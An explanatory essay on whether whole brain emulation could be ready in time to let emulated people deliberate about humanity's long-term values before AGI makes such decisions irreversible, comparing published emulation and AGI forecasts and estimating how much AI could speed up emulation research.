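# Whether brain emulation could arrive before humanity's long-term values must be settled

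## What emulated deliberation would need, and by when

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human or a mouse. According to a 2026 memo on AI strategy, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a faithful emulation is not yet possible even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring diagram biologists have had for nearly forty years.

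People have suggested using emulations to help humanity work out what it ultimately values. The proposal is to scan volunteers' brains, run the copies faster than biological speed, and let them reflect before anyone makes the decisions that permanently fix humanity's values. The copies might do decades of thinking in a few calendar years.

The urgency comes from artificial intelligence. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or human-level AI) would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This would be a form of lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions become so stable that they shape the future for a very long time. The paper focuses on feasibility and says much less about whether anyone would build such institutions.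 It also notes that humane values may need some stability to survive at all. The fear is of locking in the wrong values. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* uses the Romans as an example. If they had been able to fix their morals two thousand years ago, the ethics of a slave-owning empire would still govern everyone.

The ideal is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out its values before doing anything irreversible. Emulated deliberation is a way to do some of that reflection if there is not enough time for all of it.

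### The copies who report back

A thought experiment from moral philosophy shows why emulated deliberation appeals. A woman who wonders whether she values the right things imagines a version of herself outside the world, with unlimited time and patience. This version can look closely at any life and watch how history would have gone if some detail had been different. It can also copy itself, bring in other people to argue with, or found a parliament. One copy can try out a risky line of thought while others watch for signs that it has gone astray. When the copies have deliberated as much as they want, they tell her what they have come to value.

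This extends what people already do when they sleep on a decision or ask what they would think if they were calmer or knew more. It also explains how a person could be wrong about her own values even if there are no moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes.

The copies' answer may depend on the order in which they met the arguments. It may also be impossible to say, neutrally, whether an argument's effect on them was enlightenment or manipulation. If a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, they will think it opened their eyes, though their former selves would have called it brainwashing. The longer the copies deliberate, the stranger they become to the woman they were copied from. There is also no obvious place to stop, since she could always have asked for more copies or more years of thought.

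A real emulation would inherit all of these problems, but the procedure only has to be better than deciding now, not perfect. The usual suggestion is to proceed in small steps, each of which the person would endorse before taking it. Done this way, a few decades of careful thought by recognisable people might help a good deal. Nobody knows how many years would be enough, and the number matters for the timing because thirty years would be far easier to fit in than ten thousand.

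### Emulation and simulation

The copies in the thought experiment are the woman herself, thinking. Whether a computer model could stand in for them depends on whether it is a simulation or an emulation, a distinction that *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts from earlier work by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a brain's outputs but does not necessarily reproduce the causes inside the brain that produced them. An emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces those causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

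A language model trained on one person's diary can convincingly imitate her style and repeat her opinions. If asked about a part of her childhood that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a memory, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the brain that wrote it. An emulation of her brain would recall the actual memory or report that there was none.

For deliberation this is a serious weakness in simulations, since the point of reflection is to reach views that are not yet in the diary. It bears on an objection in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, that emulations probably would not reveal much about human values that people and language models could not reveal more cheaply. That seems plausible for the values people hold today, but less so for the values they would hold after thirty more years of thought, which a language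 model could only guess at and living people would take thirty years to reach. The memo considers only whether emulations could reduce the risks of the first transition to AGI and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking), and explicitly leaves aside any part they might play in a long reflection.

A brain emulation can be person-preserving or generic. A person-preserving emulation copies one individual, including that person's memories, character and way of reasoning. A generic emulation combines data from many brains and does not reproduce any one person. It could meet the causal definition of an emulation without having memories of a childhood.

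### Recording, mapping, running

Zanichelli and colleagues name three capabilities that emulation requires: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running the model in a body.

Neural activity must be recorded while the animal or person is alive. Electrodes record hundreds or a few thousand neurons with millisecond precision. Optical methods, which make active neurons glow under a microscope, cover far more cells but often miss individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. Modellers use some of the recordings to set the parameters that anatomy doesn't determine and hold back the rest to test the model. No method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

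Mapping a brain happens after death and destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice. Software then traces every neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers have complete connectomes for the roundworm and the fruit fly. They have imaged about one cubic millimetre of human brain at the necessary resolution.

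To run the model, researchers must find the rules by which the scanned neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) compute and change, a task called functionalisation. Programmers must also translate sights, sounds and hormone levels into signals for the model, and its activity back into movement or speech. This translation may be fairly easy for an emulation whose job is to think. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, an introduction to the idea of simulated copies of specific people, suggests that a plain virtual office with a virtual computer would be enough for most remote work.

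The main difficulty is that mapping can scale up to larger brains, but recording probably can't. Researchers can take as long as they need to image dead tissue, whereas recording every cell in a living mammal runs into physical limits. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how structure gives rise to function in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply those rules to larger brains. A copy of a particular person would rest almost entirely on a map of her dead brain and on rules learned from other brains. This delays the first useful emulation by an amount that depends on how well the rules transfer, but it doesn't change the date by which humanity needs one.

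### Four conditions for useful deliberation

To help settle anyone's values, an emulation would have to do more than meet the definition. It would have to emulate a particular person, be able to learn and change its mind, have passed tests, and run fast enough.

The woman in the thought experiment has a reason to listen to her copies, because they started out as her. A generic emulation wouldn't start out as any particular person, so that reason doesn't apply to it. It might still be a capable thinker, but its starting values would depend on whose brains the builders used and how they combined them, so the dispute over values would become a dispute over the design. Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave the preservation of personality out of their report. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* interprets the best-known estimate of the cost and timing of a human emulation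 as an estimate for a generic one. The date in such a forecast is too early for deliberation by copies of a particular person, and the forecast gives no way to tell by how much.

Most demonstrations so far run with frozen synapses, so signals pass through the network but no connection strengthens, weakens or disappears. The memo's author expects a frozen human emulation to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. It could perhaps answer a question, but it could not be persuaded of anything because it could not remember the argument the next day. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by how long they can keep learning, from not at all, through seconds and days, up to years. Reflection about values needs learning that continues for years, which depends on the update rules, the part of functionalisation that governs how synapses and cells change over minutes to years.

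Testing matters because a faulty copy might seem perfectly sane. The memo's author expects an emulation with slightly wrong update rules to be recognisably the same person but with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality, like someone after long exposure to a drug. If that copy came back after ten subjective years with new moral views, an observer would struggle to tell whether arguments or errors had changed its mind. Checks against recorded brain activity would not settle the matter, because the recordings cover short periods. Researchers have the first standard benchmarks for predicting such activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field still lacks standard criteria that also cover behaviour and responses to deliberate disturbance. A mistake in the scan may be impossible to correct, since the original brain no longer exists. The timeline therefore depends on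 when the first emulation has been tested, which could be well after the first emulation can talk.

How fast emulations would need to run depends on how much time remains. By the memo's estimate, early emulations would run at most about five times as fast as a living brain.

### The two dates

The timing depends on three more terms. The deadline is the date after which nobody can, in practice, change a given decision about long-term values. The lag is the time between the arrival of AGI and the first tested, usable, person-preserving emulation. Speed-up is the number of years of thinking an emulation gets through in one calendar year. Then:

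subjective years of reflection = speed-up × (deadline − date of the first tested emulation)

If emulation comes after AGI, the date of the first tested emulation is the date of AGI plus the lag. Some invented dates show how the formula behaves:

5 × (2045 − 2040) = 25, but 5 × (2045 − 2045) = 0, and 1,000 × (2045 − 2045) = 0.

If emulation arrives on or after the deadline, no speed-up helps. When it arrives earlier, each year of delay removes a number of years of thought equal to the speed-up, so the arrival date and the deadline matter more the faster emulations run.

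Living people who started deliberating in 2026 would have 19 years before the same deadline, without any new technology. The emulation in the first case, which arrives five years before the deadline and runs five times as fast, would have 25 years, only six more. Emulations have other advantages, such as not ageing, and many copies could explore different arguments in parallel, but extra copies do not give any one of them more years to think. Some of the bracket must also be left for the rest of the world to hear the conclusions, check them and act on them before the deadline.

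The deadline also depends on the decision. Finnveden and colleagues give examples of things an institution might lock in, including a ban on certain weapons, reverence for some religion, and a rule always to do what a particular group of people would have wanted. The last leaves far more for later thought to settle than the others, so an emulation could arrive too late for one decision but in time for another.

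Emulations that arrive late might still have a different use. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could store whole human minds and ask them about choices that come up later. To prevent drift, it could restart a mind from its original state each time. Such a copy could apply old values to new cases, but deliberation requires being able to change one's mind, which the restarts are meant to prevent.

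Opinions differ on every term in the formula. Some expect emulation to take many decades and arrive long after transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and the pace of science as much as the industrial revolution did). Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls human-scale emulation in our lifetime "a monumental task". Others, including Cold Takes, think advanced AI could speed up science so much that emulations follow it quickly. Still others would rather postpone the deadline by keeping irreversible decisions open until emulations, or some other means of careful reflection, are ready.

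## The view that emulation comes decades after transformative AI

The main forecasts for a human brain emulation run from the late 2040s into the twenty-second century. Recent forecasts for human-level AI run from 2027 to about 2050. If both sets are roughly right, emulation will arrive decades after human-level AI, too late to help humanity settle any questions that AI forces it to settle soon.

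People who hold this view can still think emulation is possible, and even likely eventually. They only need to think that transformative AI will come first, and that emulation will follow too late to meet the deadline for settling humanity's long-term values. The published dates make a strong case for this, but forecasters reached them by very different methods and were not all forecasting the same thing.

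### A model built from guesses

The most explicit forecast for emulation comes from a Monte Carlo model, a calculation repeated many times with randomly drawn inputs to see how often each answer comes up. Sandberg (2014) assumed in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that an emulation needs enough computing power, a project rich enough to buy it, a machine that can scan at least one human brain in sufficient detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model.

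Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs, so each run of the model draws a level of detail at random, which determines how much computation the emulation requires. Sandberg centred this draw on detailed models of neurons' electrical behaviour. The run then draws a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every order of magnitude equally likely, and a curve for the future price of computing. Sandberg fitted these curves to historical data and allowed them to level off eventually. The hardware date is the first year in which the budget is enough to buy the required computation.

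The run also draws a year, within three decades of 2014, when large-scale work on scanning and interpreting brains begins in earnest. Sandberg expected scanning to succeed about ten years after that, give or take ten, because it is mostly engineering. He gave neuroscience a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, since he saw no good way to predict how long an open-ended scientific problem will take. The emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

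arrival = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Among those that succeeded, a quarter had an emulation before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4 per cent had one before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

The median of 2064 leaves out the roughly one-fifth of scenarios in which computers never became good enough. Including them puts the median somewhere between 2064 and 2080. Sandberg warns against treating the one-fifth figure as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation never happens, because it follows from rough guesses about what a brain computes.

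The result depends heavily on how one extrapolates the price of computing. With a different historical data set, the median moves to 2059, but just over half of the scenarios fail, so there is no year by which half of all scenarios succeed. With a plain exponential curve, which follows the slower long-run trend in computing, the median moves to 2115. Sandberg says that the model mostly combines his own guesses and that readers should be very skeptical of its predictions. I would treat 2064 as one informed person's carefully worked-out opinion.

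Hardware also looks less likely to be the slowest piece than it did in 2014. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of the field, estimates in an essay for Asimov Press that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible model neurons would take about 20,000 of today's graphics processors. He thinks the main shortage is of biological data. Sandberg's scenarios mostly call for more detailed neurons than Schons's estimate assumes, so the two don't directly conflict. If Schons is right, though, Sandberg's model would give an earlier date, because the date depends on when the last of three hurdles is cleared, and removing one can't delay that. Sandberg doesn't report how much earlier it would be.

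### What neuroscientists expect

The latest predicted dates for emulation come from *What are memories made of?*, a survey of 312 neuroscientists that Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie ran between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 were specialists in engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and the other 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The researchers asked for the years by which respondents were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. An emulation counted as successful only if its behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's.

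| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are median answers, and those for human emulation are imprecise because respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years, which went from 2095 to 2125 to 2150 to 2200. A median of 2125 therefore means roughly "early in the next century". That is still about sixty years later than Sandberg's median.

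Of the people the invitation reached, only 12 per cent of the engram specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists took part. Strong views about emulation probably didn't affect who responded, because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. Two of the three authors hold posts in organisations that preserve brains or bodies, and one of them sits on the board of CryoDAO, the research association that funded the work. If those interests had any effect, it was probably towards optimism, which makes the late dates harder to dismiss.

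Expertise in neuroscience doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting how fast the field will progress, and few of the respondents can have worked on anything like an industrial scanning project. Their answers are better evidence on whether a dead brain holds enough information for emulation, which is closer to their own work. The researchers asked them to imagine a detailed structural map of one animal's brain and recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. The median respondent saw a 40 per cent chance that an emulation built from these could, even in theory, reproduce the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. With recordings from the same animal's brain cells, the figure rose to 62 per cent.

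For copying a particular person, that 40 per cent matters more than the date, because the copy would depend on such a map, and the median respondent thinks this is more likely to fail than to work. On the related question of whether any long-term memories could be decoded from a preserved brain, answers clustered near 10 and 75 per cent. So the field seems to be split between people who expect the method to work and people who don't, with few in between. In the second group's view, a person-preserving emulation made this way would come much later than 2125 or never.

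### A costed estimate

Schons gives earlier dates. He thinks a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could exist in three to eight years if a project spends about $100 million on data. If that succeeds, he estimates that a first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

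He calls these numbers optimistic and thinks the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human emulation 20 to 50 years longer, which puts the human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. The later part of that range overlaps with Sandberg's range and with the early part of the neuroscientists'.

Schons says his estimates are for a generic emulation, since researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to get enough. He considers copying an individual a further, more speculative step. His is the earliest of the three human forecasts and is for the least demanding kind of emulation. The other two are for an emulation of an actual brain that someone has scanned or copied.

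The startup Eon Systems, which has connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body, aims to move faster. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, it plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one. Eon has published its brain model, which builds on a 2024 academic paper, but The Decoder reports that it had not released the work connecting the model to the body. A startup's target is weak evidence about dates, but the mouse is still a useful test because the forecasts disagree about it and the answer will come soon enough to matter. A validated mouse emulation before 2040 would fit Schons's estimate, whereas the median neuroscientist gives it less than one chance in ten.

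### When forecasters expect AGI

AI forecasters disagree too, though over a shorter span. The earliest prominent dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI systems very rapidly taking over research. Its members forecast several milestones. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers to do so. A superhuman AI researcher could take over AI research as a whole. The milestone closest to AGI is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

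In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated the date of the automated coder in three ways: from how much AI speeds up programmers, from AI companies' revenue, and from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Their preferred method uses the programmers' speed-up, which they call uplift. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, put present uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Then:

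months until the automated coder = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That points to the spring of 2028. The three methods gave similar dates, which gave Kokotajlo some confidence. Their agreement is some evidence, but the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and acknowledge that their existing views may have biased those choices. Brendan Halstead thought the full model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent.

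By November the group had changed its forecasts again. thezvi's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes its new forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. Until then, Eli Lifland had expected one around 2030. The group's members also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

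The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that its progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. I think this is enough evidence to take the early dates seriously, but not to build a plan on them. thezvi, who broadly welcomes the new forecast, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

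Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The length of the real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests predicted. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and ordinary work is messier. If Naam's data are the better guide, AGI will arrive later than the AI Futures Project forecasts, though his comparison doesn't show how many years later.

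The group's own record also shows how much such forecasts can change. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 that August, and to December 2030 by January 2026. Less than a year later, it was back to about 2028.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a much slower forecast from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). The panellists estimated when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The panellists put the chance that it happens by 2100 at about 80 per cent, so medians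 without that assumption would be later.

This is more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's forecast because the two groups expect different rates of progress, not because their definitions differ. An AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task would come close to meeting the panel's definition as well. The institute published its results in June, five months before the METR report, and some panellists would presumably give earlier dates today.

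### The two sets of dates together

| Forecast | What would exist | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emulation** | | | |
| Sandberg, 2014 | A running model of a scanned human brain | Median 2064; middle half 2053 to 2080 | Random scenarios drawn from one researcher's assumptions |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 | A human emulation that behaves just as the original would | Median 2125; 10% by 2075, 90% by 2200 | Survey of neuroscientists |
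| Schons for Asimov Press, 2026 | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | One researcher's optimistic estimate, from expert interviews and technology trends |
| Eon Systems, in The Decoder | A mouse emulation | Within two years of the announcement | Company target |
| **AI** | | | |
| AI Futures Project, in thezvi, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 | Extrapolation and judgement, assuming no deliberate slowdown |
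| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Panel survey |

How long the lag looks depends on which rows one pairs. Taking 2028 as the AI Futures Project's central date and 2048 for Schons's late 2040s, simple subtraction gives the years from AGI to a human emulation:

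| | Schons, about 2048 | Sandberg, 2064 | Neuroscientists, 2125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI about 2028 | 20 | 36 | 97 |
| AGI in 2050 | −2 | 14 | 75 |

Only one pairing of forecasts puts emulation before transformative AI, and only by two years. It combines the slowest AI forecast with a date for generic emulation that its author calls optimistic. Copies of particular people would come later, and a short delay would erase the two-year lead. So I think the current forecasts favour the sceptical view, though by less than the headline dates suggest.

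The forecasts also overlap considerably, which their medians don't show. In a quarter of Sandberg's successful scenarios, about a fifth of all his scenarios, an emulation exists by 2053. The expert panel's median implies an even chance that AGI comes after 2050. Taken at face value, these numbers imply a real but minority chance that emulation comes first. If AGI arrives in 2028, there is essentially no chance, since Sandberg considered an emulation before 2030 very unlikely.

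The choice of rows changes how much reflection an emulation could do before a deadline. Suppose, for illustration, that some decision about long-term values becomes irreversible ten years after AGI. If AGI arrives in 2028, the deadline is 2038, and every forecast puts a human emulation well after that. If AGI arrives in 2050, the deadline is 2060. An emulation that arrived in 2048 and ran at five times biological speed would then have 5 × 12 = 60 years of thought before the deadline, while one that arrived in 2064 would have none.

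The emulation dates are more uncertain than the AI dates. The central AI dates span 22 years, from 2028 to 2050, while the central emulation dates span almost eighty. Kokotajlo's revisions moved the AGI date by about three years at most, which hardly changes a lag of 36 or 97 years. Learning whether Schons or the median neuroscientist is closer to the truth would change the estimated lag far more.

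### If AI stalls

The sceptical view is weakest if AI progress slows sharply before AGI. Koene (2024) bases an argument on that possibility in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, starting from a claim in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner thinks AI is going through a rapid, one-off expansion in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He expects growth of more than ten orders of magnitude this decade, whereas Moore's law at its best delivered between one and one and a half per decade.

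The expansion can't last, because spending can hardly grow beyond computing clusters that cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, companies can specialise their chips for AI only once, and the industry will run short of talented people to hire. Aschenbrenner concludes that AGI will most likely come by around the end of the decade, and that if it doesn't, it might be a long way off.

Koene takes up the second possibility. If clusters of that size don't produce AGI, he argues, building bigger ones is unlikely to be worth the money, because hiring human researchers would be cheaper. Progress would then depend on new ideas, many of which might have to come from studying the human brain. He recommends emulation over neuroscience in general because he thinks the brain's abilities depend on several algorithms working together, which studies of one region at a time would miss. Tracing the circuits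 of a particular brain also lets researchers test causes, whereas much neuroscience finds only correlations.

This is a reasonable hedge, and it costs little compared with what companies spend on AI. The bet looked better in 2024 than it does now, since METR's findings suggest that AI has begun to speed up its own development. But the window Aschenbrenner describes runs until the early 2030s, and Naam's data are a reason not to rule out the other possibility.

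A stall would delay AGI by an unknown number of years. Its effect on emulation would depend on why AI had stalled and on what emulation still needed. If computing stopped getting cheaper and emulation still needed far more of it, both would be delayed, as in the version of Sandberg's model with slow hardware growth, where the median is 2115. But if AI stalled after companies had built their giant clusters, a lot of hardware would be available. Sandberg allowed emulation projects at most $1 billion for computing. In his model, a tenfold larger budget has the same effect as a tenfold fall in price, which takes seven to ten years at the pace Aschenbrenner gives for Moore's law. A project that could use a $100 billion cluster would therefore have enough computing 13 to 20 years earlier than one with $1 billion, and scanning or neuroscience would then probably set the date. Emulation has its best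 chance of coming first in this scenario.

Koene wants emulation research because it might lead to AGI, which complicates matters for people who want emulations for deliberation. Engineers could use an insight about how the brain learns long before anyone finished copying a person, so a successful effort to speed up emulation might bring AGI forward too, and emulations could still arrive too late to help.

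### Forecasts that leave out AI's help

The arrival dates of AGI and emulation surely affect each other, so subtracting one median from the other isn't a reliable way to estimate the gap. If AGI arrives in 2028, scientists would have its help for 36 years before Sandberg's median date for emulation and for 97 years before the neuroscientists'. A forecast that leaves out this help doesn't apply to that scenario.

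Sandberg's model doesn't include AI. It assumes that nothing else affects how long scanning and neuroscience take, and he notes that even progress in one doesn't speed up the other. The survey question, as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report it, didn't mention AI, so some respondents may have allowed for it and others not, and there is no way to tell which did. The survey's date, the latest in the comparison, is therefore also the hardest to interpret.

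Schons did consider AI. He thought human emulation absurd in 2023 but now finds it plausible, partly because of a Google tool that uses machine learning to trace neurons and cuts human checking about eightyfold. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but he doubts that these gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of them done in a laboratory. Chemistry and physics limit how quickly tissue can be prepared. Technicians need years of practice, the equipment is expensive, and research on human brains raises ethical problems that more computing won't solve.

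These are good reasons to expect a lag of some years even with very capable AI, but they are less persuasive for a lag of several decades, because Schons was judging AI as a set of tools for human researchers. He didn't estimate how long the same steps would take if AI systems as good as the best human experts planned the experiments, designed the machines and ran many approaches at once.

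## The view that advanced AI would soon deliver emulation

The argument that emulation would soon follow AGI assumes that AI systems would do the research themselves. On this view, most of the work still needed to emulate a human brain is intellectual, such as designing experiments, writing software, tracing neurons through images and finding out why something failed. AI as good as the best human experts would make this work fast and cheap. The rest is physical work on tissue, much of which a well-funded project could do in parallel by buying more machines. An emulation could therefore follow AGI within a few years, or even one.

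The idea predates the latest AI forecasts. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists a talk by David Dalrymple of Oxford University on rethinking uploading (the emulation of a particular person) given ten-year AI timelines. The organiser of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about Dalrymple's plan in which Sandberg took part, called the plan "huge if true". Whether advanced AI would soon deliver emulation depends on how much of the work is thinking, and on how much of the rest could be spread across many machines with enough money.

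### What AI has sped up so far

AI's effect is easiest to measure in tracing neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging for a complete mouse connectome would cost $200 to $300 million, and that paying people to correct the software's tracing would cost another $7 to $21 billion, as Schons recounts for Asimov Press. PATHFINDER, a Google tool that came out in 2025, cuts this checking about eightyfold. Google trained it on thousands of neurons that people had already verified. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how much the result resembles a real neuron and rejects implausible joins.

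If the eightyfold figure held for a whole mouse brain, the checking would cost roughly $90 to $260 million, about as much as the imaging. The project as a whole would become 25 to 38 times cheaper. After that, better tracing could save less than half of the remaining cost, because even a perfect tool would leave the full bill for imaging. Time behaves the same way when one job has to wait for another:

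time with AI = thinking time ÷ speed-up + physical time

However large the speed-up, the total can't fall below the physical time.

The laboratory work has been slow for reasons that better analysis wouldn't remove. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus needed five years and hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and scan the same animal's brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies a shortage of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms", as the main barrier. This counts against the view that most of the remaining work is thinking.

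In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or by instructing people, and invents new methods. He objects to treating it only as a way of analysing data that people have collected. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology arguably comes from about one major discovery a year, usually of a tool for measuring or altering living things. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for gene editing. Amodei concludes that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

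Brain mapping gives him some support. One of his examples is expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, in which scientists swell tissue with a polymer until synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. This idea removed a great deal of physical work, since scientists no longer need electron microscopes, and they can also stain particular proteins. Some obstacles that look physical are also partly software problems. Nobody has recorded all the neurons of a crawling roundworm, partly because no current algorithm can follow its body as it twists.

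Still, PATHFINDER's gain has been demonstrated, while Amodei's tenfold gain is a guess about a much more capable kind of system. He defines powerful AI as, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled doesn't help much here, because it concerns AI development, where most experiments run on computers. There is good evidence that AI makes analysis cheap. It is plausible that AI would also make laboratory neuroscience fast, but this is largely untested.

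### A timetable of about a year

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, published early in 2026 by the LessWrong forum user djbinder, sets out what would happen if AGI arrived tomorrow. Djbinder used Anthropic's AI model Claude extensively for the rough calculations. Djbinder doubts that emulations would be of much use during the transition to AGI, so enthusiasm for emulation probably didn't shorten the paper's timetable.

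| Step | Time | What AI shortens | What AI can't shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalisation | 3 to 12 months | Choosing experiments; replacing some of them with simulations | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
| Validation on mice | 2 to 4 months | Tracing neurons; working out why an emulation misbehaves | Scanning each brain takes weeks, and one or two rounds are the likely minimum |
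| Human scan | 2 to 4 months | Tracing neurons; planning the work | Preparing the tissue chemically takes several weeks |

These steps largely have to happen in this order. Researchers can't learn much from a mouse emulation until functionalisation has given them a first set of rules. Since a scan destroys the brain, they shouldn't scan a person until the mouse emulation works.

The shortest times in the table add up to seven months and the longest to twenty. The memo's author gives about six months as the very optimistic figure, which assumes that simulations replace most of the experiments, everything works the first time, and the project spends around $10 billion on equipment. The author considers more than twelve months more realistic. The memo's opening summary is more cautious, with emulation arriving "several years after AGI, but probably not several months after".

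Money shortens the human scan more than anything else. A project with four times as many microscopes, workers and rooms finishes in about a quarter of the time, though it can't take less than the several weeks the chemistry needs. Money can't make neurons mature faster. AI might avoid part of that delay by simulating synapses molecule by molecule. A simulated measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but a very capable AI could improve the simulation software. The author still expects the project to need at least one real batch of neurons to check the rules that the simulations produce.

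Work done before AGI would hardly shorten the timetable. The author estimates that everything the field achieves before then will save about one month if AGI is five years away, and about three months if it is twenty years away. Functionalisation is the slowest step, and the author thinks researchers can't do most of it without AI that is already close to AGI. Even a finished mouse connectome might omit some molecular detail that later proves important. These savings are guesses, but they follow from the author's assumption that once AGI arrives, AI will soon redo most of the work people did before it.

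### How a year could become several

Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of dependent steps, and he is right that they won't multiply. When steps run one after another, their times add up, so making every step ten times faster makes the whole project ten times faster and no more. Each step can also fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the work has 24 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding the first time. The chance that they all do is

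0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08

so the six-month figure describes an unusually lucky project. On average, such a project would have to repeat a step two or three times. If each repeat costs a month or two, the delay comes to roughly three to five months. Ordinary failures would stretch the year without bringing back the decades in the unaided forecasts.

A mistaken assumption would take longer to fix. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might turn out to need hundreds of different molecular labels rather than a few. If scientists learned this from a failed mouse emulation, they would have to change how they stain and scan tissue, and perhaps redo the experiments on learning, before they could try again.

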